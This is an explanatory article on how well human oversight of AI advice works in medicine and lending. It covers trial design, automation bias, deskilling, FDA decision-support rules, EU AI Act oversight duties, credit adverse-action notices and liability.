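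People can still contribute, despite the poor average for synergy. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses on more than 2,100 vignettes. Pooling the diagnoses of doctors and AI models was more accurate than using either group's alone, because the two groups made different mistakes. As with the formula that combined radiologists' estimates with an AI's, doctors don't have to decide which diagnosis to believe.

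People may also get better at that job with practice, which most experiments don't include. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had one session, about 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. When people saw explanations but got no feedback, synergy was clearly negative (*g* = −0.31). When they got both, it was positive (*g* = 0.30), but that estimate is based on 24 results and the true effect could be zero.

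No study in the set randomly varied whether participants got feedback, so something else about the studies may explain the difference. But if feedback makes explanations useful, many of the experiments with disappointing results tested explanations when they were least likely to help, because participants got no feedback. Those conditions can be realistic, since a radiologist often never learns whether a patient had pneumonia.

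### Lay participants and frequent errors

Lay participants are easier to recruit than doctors or loan officers, but they may use AI differently. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, benefited less from AI than other participants. But the studies with crowdworkers may have used different tasks, so professionals wouldn't necessarily benefit more in the same experiment. A bigger problem is that lay people usually lack the knowledge that would justify overriding the AI, such as what an old rib fracture looks like.

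A simulated AI lets researchers choose which answers are wrong. Real models tend to fail on particular kinds of cases, such as blurred images or rare diseases, and experienced users can learn to be careful with those. If researchers scatter the errors at random, participants have no pattern to learn.

Researchers also tend to make the AI wrong more often than it would be in real use. If an AI is wrong 5% of the time, someone who makes 28 decisions will see only one or two errors, too few to measure over-reliance. In the breast-imaging simulation with trainee radiologists, about half of the AI's estimates were wrong.

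Researchers can partly correct for this by recalculating the net effect at different error rates. Suppose advice raises accuracy by 10 points when it is right and lowers it by 30 when it is wrong. If it is wrong half the time, the net effect is a loss of 10 points. If it is wrong 5% of the time, the net effect is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 30, a gain of 8 points.

That correction assumes that people treat advice the same way however often it is wrong. Wang and Baiocchi cite studies in which an algorithm's early mistakes made people sceptical of its later advice. A participant who has just caught five errors in ten cases will probably check the next one, while a doctor who hasn't noticed an error for a month may not. An experiment full of errors can therefore overstate the overall harm an AI would do at work and understate how likely people are to miss each rare error.

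### Do better decisions lead to better outcomes?

Many studies measure the quality of decisions or notes because outcomes require far larger trials. An invented example shows how much larger. Suppose an AI raises the share of correct treatment decisions from 60% to 70%, and one in 20 of the corrected decisions prevents a treatment failure. Failures then fall by half a percentage point, say from 2% to 1.5%. For a standard trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of patients needed in each arm is roughly

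16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²,

where *p* is the average rate across the two arms and *d* is the difference between them. Detecting the better decisions takes about 360 patients per arm, but detecting the fall in failures takes about 11,000. Trials that randomise clinicians instead of patients need more still.

The Penda trial found better decisions but no clear change in outcomes. A trial could find this whether the AI helps patients or only improves the paperwork. MASAI was large enough to measure interval cancers, but Sánchez points out that deaths from breast cancer were not among its outcomes.

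Users' opinions are weaker evidence of whether a design works than the quality of their decisions. *Real world human LLM interactions*, in which physicians rated LLM answers to real clinical questions, concluded that clinicians' satisfaction alone may not be a reliable way to validate decision support.

### Would the refused applicants have repaid?

Lenders have a different problem with outcomes, because they never learn whether the applicants they refuse would have repaid. Suppose officers refuse 60 applicants whom the model would accept. As in the earlier example, the lender gains £300 on each repaid loan and loses £2,700 on each default.

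| How many of the 60 would have defaulted | Profit from approving all 60 | Effect of the officers' refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (5%) | £9,000 | Cost the lender £9,000 |
| 6 (10%) | £0 | None |
| 12 (20%) | −£18,000 | Saved the lender £18,000 |

The lender's records are identical in all three cases, so no one can tell from them whether the officers did well. Studies that examine only approved loans have the same gap. For example, the comparison of officers and AI at the Chinese small-business lender could not count any good borrowers the officers turned away.

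The most direct solution is to approve some of these applicants at random. If the lender approved 200 of them over several years and 20 defaulted, the estimated default rate would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 15%. That range still wouldn't show whether refusing them was profitable. If the true rate were instead 20%, the lender would lose about £60,000 on the 200 loans, and about 40 borrowers would have debts they couldn't repay.

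Otherwise, the lender has to make strong assumptions, for example that refused applicants would have repaid as often as approved ones with the same model score. But the officer may have refused them because of information the model didn't have, such as a contract the business was about to lose. The assumption would then make the officer's decisions look worse than they were.

A lender that assigns applications to officers at random could instead compare strict and lenient officers. If the strict officer approves 70 of 100 applicants and four default, while the lenient one approves 80 of another 100 and six default, the ten extra approvals seem to have brought two extra defaults, a rate of 20%. This works only if the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict one would. If one cares about cash flow and the other about experience, they may approve different people. The method also can't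 estimate how often applicants whom even the lenient officer would refuse would default.

### Do people keep using the AI?

SHAKED, an emergency-department assistant built on several LLMs, gave good advice that doctors gradually stopped reading. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week study of SHAKED, published in *Nature Medicine*, with 1,138 patients in two parallel emergency units, one with the AI and one without. Expert reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no adverse events.

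Doctors' use of SHAKED fell from 68% to 30% over the study. The odds that a doctor would open it also fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift (odds ratio 0.72, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.83). At that rate, a doctor with a 70% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have a 39% chance after four hours and a 14% chance after eight.

Yesil attributes the falling use to tiredness during shifts. That could explain why doctors used SHAKED less late in the day, but doctors start each shift fresh, so it doesn't explain a decline over four weeks. Doctors may have lost interest, or learned which patients it was useful for. They were much more likely to use it for radiology consultations, which suggests some deliberate choice.

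Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter with SHAKED, but this difference was not significant. Low use would shrink any benefit. For example, if a tool saves 20 minutes each time doctors open it, and they open it for 30% of patients, it saves an average of six minutes per patient. The comparison is therefore a fair test of offering doctors SHAKED, but it reveals little about what the tool could do if they used it consistently.

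The developers report larger benefits in routine use at Rambam hospital in Haifa, where they say the system has cut the time needed to admit patients by an hour and the wait for specialists by 25 minutes (Ynetnews, *A New Era of Emergency Medicine*, 2026). The software or its use may have improved since the study. But waiting times also change with staffing and the season, so testing these claims requires a comparison with similar patients treated without the AI over the same period.

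### Does using AI weaken people's own skills?

People who come to depend on an AI may do worse when it is unavailable. Sánchez describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues that compared colonoscopies performed without AI before and after doctors began using AI routinely. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

A fall of six percentage points is worrying because missed adenomas can become cancer. But the study was observational and had no group of doctors who never used AI, so another change over the same period could explain the result. Doctors might have been busier, or the later patients might have been at lower risk. Doctors might also have saved the AI for patients they thought likely to have growths, leaving lower-risk patients for the examinations without it.

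Suppose doctors find adenomas in 40% of older patients and 15% of younger ones, and their skill never changes. For the overall rate to fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, the share of older patients would have to drop from about 54% to 30%. A change in age alone would have to be large to explain the fall, although several smaller changes could add up to the same effect. Sánchez treats the finding as a signal that needs further testing and says the evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting such effects are.

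In randomised trials, the AI helped doctors find more adenomas, so even a real decline in their unaided skill would not show that they should stop using it. The decline would matter when the software failed, when a doctor moved to a hospital without it, or when the AI missed a growth the doctor would once have noticed.

### Measuring change over time

Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials and found that only 51 examined whether the effect of AI changed with repeated use or continued after people lost access to it. In July 2026, they proposed measuring four separate effects. An invented example gives the accuracy of four groups of doctors in the eighth week of a trial.

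| Doctors' access to the AI | Accuracy in week eight |
|---|---|
| Never | 70% |
| For the first time this week | 80% |
| Since week one | 76% |
| Weeks one to seven, but not this week | 66% |

The immediate effect is the benefit to doctors using the AI for the first time, 80 − 70 = 10 points. The habituation effect is the change that comes from having used it before, 76 − 80 = −4 points. Their sum is the global effect, 6 points, and a trial comparing permanent access with no access would measure only this total. The skilling effect is 66 − 70 = −4 points, meaning that doctors who lose the AI do worse than if they had never had it. The colonoscopy study was an attempt to measure the skilling effect without the group that never used AI.

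To estimate all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial. It randomly assigns some people to have the AI throughout and some never to have it. A third group starts using it at different times, and a fourth starts with it and loses it at different times. The AI can keep running while it is hidden, so researchers know what it would have recommended.

A common alternative is to randomise each case, so a doctor might have the AI for one patient but not the next. The same doctors then work in both conditions, but they never get used to having the AI all the time. Suppose an AI is right on 90% of yes-or-no cases, and constant use would gradually make doctors 20 points more likely to agree with it, whether it is right or wrong. Their overall accuracy would gain 18 points from the cases where the AI is right and lose 2 from the others, a net gain of 16. If doctors have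 the AI for only half their cases and the habit grows half as strong, the trial would measure only 8 of those points.

The double wedge needs many participants because it divides them into many groups. In simulations of growing automation bias, it needed at least about 175 decision-makers to estimate the average overall effect more accurately than randomising each case. When the bias was a quarter as strong, it needed nearly 3,700. Few hospitals could run a useful double-wedge trial alone, since the median trial had 89 decision-makers. Colleagues in different groups may also influence one another, in which case researchers might have to randomise whole departments.

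The method assumes that the AI stays the same throughout the trial. If a supplier replaces the LLM in week five, doctors' results in week eight could reflect the new model, their growing experience or both. Researchers would need to keep the old version running until the trial ends, or at least record the date of the change and analyse the two periods separately.

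## What do laws and regulators require of the design?

Laws and regulators mostly require that professionals can understand and reject an AI's advice, that people refused credit can learn why, and that software does not make certain important decisions alone. They also expect organisations to keep monitoring their models. But they rarely require evidence that the people overseeing an AI catch its mistakes.

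### Can the clinician check the basis of the advice?

In the United States, software that supports diagnosis or treatment can count as a medical device, which may need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before sale. In 2016, Congress excluded some software that advises health professionals. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

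1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

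To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language who the software is for, what data it needs, and how they built and tested it. The output should also show relevant facts about the patient and point out missing or unexpected data. For example, software that suggests a blood pressure drug might show the guideline it applied, the patient's readings, and a note that it found no recent kidney test.

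The FDA thinks clinicians are unlikely to have time for this review in an emergency, so software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition. The table applies the test to several kinds of software.

| What the software does | Status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finds fractures on X-rays | Device | Analyses images |
| Lists treatment options for an irregular heartbeat | Not a device, if the doctor can review the basis | Meets all four conditions |
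| Recommends one antibiotic, when only one option is appropriate | Device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the requirements | Fails only the third condition |
| Sounds an alarm for sepsis | Device | Gives a specific, urgent output |
| Calculates a patient's own insulin dose | Device | The user is not a professional |

According to the FDA's March 2026 briefing, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, an LLM can also fall outside device regulation if it lets the clinician review the basis of its advice.

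The FDA revised this guidance on January 6, 2026 and reissued it on January 29. The revision changed how the FDA interprets the four conditions, which are set by statute. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* describes the 2022 version, under which software failed the third condition if it gave a specific diagnosis or treatment, or if it supported urgent decisions. Software that gives a single recommendation still fails, but the FDA now does not enforce its device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The same applies to software that gives a single risk score.

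Urgency now counts under the fourth condition instead of the third. The National Law Review warns that urgent tools are still more likely to be regulated as devices, and that "time-critical" could describe much of health care.

The more lenient treatment of single recommendations seems reasonable, since physicians in the sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues chose better treatments with one recommendation than with a list of options to avoid. It is less clear how a developer would show that only one option is appropriate. One of the FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic, though doctors often have several reasonable ones to choose from.

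A bigger weakness is that the fourth condition concerns what the software is meant to make possible, not what clinicians do with it. The FDA may ask for usability tests, but it has no specific recommendations on what they should show. Clinicians can miss a problem even with the relevant information on the screen, as some did when Jabbour and colleagues showed them heatmaps from biased models.

### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

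The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and the software lenders use to assess individuals' creditworthiness, but not software that detects financial fraud. *Article 14* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that overseers be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, "remain aware" of automation bias and disregard the output. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that they should be able to interrupt the system, for example with a stop button. A loan officer might therefore need to know that a model was trained on data from few self-employed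 applicants, and have the authority to approve such an applicant even if the model would refuse them.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias will be hard to enforce. They also think the Act focuses too much on developers, because the bias also depends on the design and the setting. A warning in the manual will do little to help a radiologist who has 20 seconds per scan. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But awareness may not be enough even then, since the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment followed discriminatory advice even after being warned about it.

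None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| System | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Credit scoring of individuals | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in medical devices that need an outside safety assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market by those dates | When their design changes significantly |
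| Systems already on the market and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A lender could therefore keep using a scoring model launched in November 2027 without meeting Article 14, as long as the design stayed much the same. Medical devices may also get partial exemptions. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law gives equivalent protection, and it can limit Article 14 in those cases.

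The same regulation weakened a duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that employees working with AI understood it well enough. Now they must take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level.

### What reasons must a refused applicant get?

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires an American lender that refuses credit to send the applicant an adverse-action notice, which gives the specific reasons or explains how to obtain them. This applies whether a person or a model made the decision. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) said that lenders must give applicants reasons even when they use "black-box" models, as Federal Financial Analytics reported.

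This affects the choice of model, because "your score was too low" is not a sufficient reason. Suppose a lender's limit is a 10% risk of default, and its model starts from an average risk of 8%. It adds 5 points for a recent missed payment and 2 for a new job, and subtracts 1 for a high income, giving 14%. Without the missed payment, the applicant would be at 9% and get the loan, but without the new job they would be at 12% and still be refused. The missed payment is the most useful reason to give, and stating it also lets the applicant object if the payment was on time.

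More complex models don't simply add up factors like this, so the lender has to check that its explanation method identifies what drove the result. If a loan officer refuses someone the model would have accepted, the notice has to give the officer's reasons instead.

The CFPB changed its rules under the Act in 2026, but its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) does not list adverse-action notices among the subjects changed. One change concerns disparate impact, in which a rule that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) explains that the CFPB removed all references to this form of discrimination, effective July 21, and that courts may not agree with the CFPB's interpretation. The regulator may therefore put less pressure on lenders to find out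 whether their models overstate the risk of lending to women. An individual notice is unlikely to reveal the problem, because each woman sees only the reasons given to her.

### When does a score become the decision?

US rules require creditors to give reasons when they refuse credit, but do not require a person to make the decision. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation goes further by restricting decisions that software makes alone from personal data, if they have legal or similarly significant effects. The National Law Review explains that such decisions are allowed under certain conditions, including when the person consents or a contract makes them necessary. In those two cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

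A lender might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the score suggests. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The German credit agency SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to meet their payments and supplies the scores to other companies. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. It rejected SCHUFA's argument that the agency made no decisions because its customers chose what to do with the scores. Michalsons reports that the Court then sent the case back to a court in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law provided an exemption.

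Under the ruling, a score can still be the real decision even when a person formally signs off on the outcome. If a bank's officers review 500 applicants who scored below the cutoff and approve only one, that suggests the score determines the outcome but doesn't prove it, because careful officers would also agree with an accurate model most of the time. Better evidence of human judgement would be that the officers had information beyond the score, time to consider it and authority to act on it.

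The score needs to be explained even when a person makes the decision, and applicants have a right to an explanation when software makes it. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people can ask for an understandable account of how the system used their data to reach the result.

### What must organisations monitor after release?

American bank regulators replaced their main guidance on models in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes good practice for models that a bank builds or buys. A bank should normally validate a model before using it, compare its predictions with what happened, and watch for changes in customers or markets that make it less accurate. The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", in which independent experts criticise the model and have enough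 influence to get it changed.

The guidance is not binding, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They may still act if a bank's poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance is mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that the regulators also withdrew older documents, including 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

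The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, although banks should still have suitable controls for them. It therefore covers a conventional fraud score but not an LLM that drafts suspicious activity reports. According to KPMG (2026), the regulators plan to ask for information on AI models, including generative AI and agents.

In the EU, developers of high-risk AI will need a plan for monitoring it after release. The 2026 amendment dropped a planned compulsory template, and the Commission now has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance that includes a voluntary one.

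Checking a model's predictions against outcomes does not show whether people use the predictions well. A credit model could stay accurate while tired loan officers overrode it more often and with less reason. To detect this, a bank would need to record the model's recommendation and the officer's decision for each application, along with the outcome of each loan. It would still lack outcomes for most refused applicants.

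### Does the power to override make a system safe?

The power to override an AI does not by itself make the system safe. An overseer who can understand the AI's output and stop the system will still make the results worse than the AI's alone if they reject more right answers than wrong ones, as in the invented X-ray example at the start.

There are still good reasons to require a person's involvement, even if that person is no more accurate than the AI on ordinary cases. A person can make decisions more accountable and open to challenge. An applicant can ask a loan officer to justify a refusal, and the officer can reopen the case if the model counted someone else's debt as the applicant's. A doctor can notice that a scan belongs to the wrong patient, a mistake that tests of the AI's accuracy might never include.

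Like sign-off, these requirements depend on the person having time, access to the evidence and freedom to refuse. Without these conditions, the requirement can do harm by making an unsafe system look supervised and by giving the organisation someone to blame for errors that person had little chance of catching.

Regulators could test human oversight more directly by asking developers for test results from the intended users. A developer could mix known errors into a set of realistic cases and report how many errors users caught, how many correct answers they rejected, and how the AI performed alone. This would cost more than checking that an override button exists. The results would apply only to similar users and workloads, so a hospital that doubled its doctors' caseload would need to test again.

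### Who is liable when the advice is wrong?

In lending, regulators and courts have placed duties on both the company that uses a model and the company that supplies the score. Federal Financial Analytics' *AI Adverse-Action Requirements* explains that, under the CFPB's 2022 position, lenders are responsible for adverse-action notices even if another company provides the model. In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice found that a credit agency can be making the decision even though the lender has the final say.

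Clinicians' liability is less settled. The FDA's four conditions determine whether software is a device, and Article 14 sets design requirements, but neither determines who compensates an injured patient. Negligence claims generally depend on whether the professional acted as a reasonably competent colleague would have, so following or rejecting the AI's advice does not by itself decide the claim. A radiologist who closely examined a fracture the AI had marked and recorded why it looked like an old injury would have a stronger defence than one who dismissed the mark without looking.

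Courts have issued few rulings on AI advice, so doctors have to guess how a judge or jury would view their decisions. The software's records could influence that guess, because if a radiologist misses a fracture that the AI marked, the patient's lawyer can point to the mark. If doctors think that rejecting correct advice is legally riskier than following wrong advice, they may follow the AI even when they doubt it.

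Manufacturers can also be liable under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product. A patient injured by a defect in newly marketed software may be able to claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. The patient would still have to show that the software was defective, and a single wrong answer may not be enough, because even a good diagnostic system makes some mistakes.
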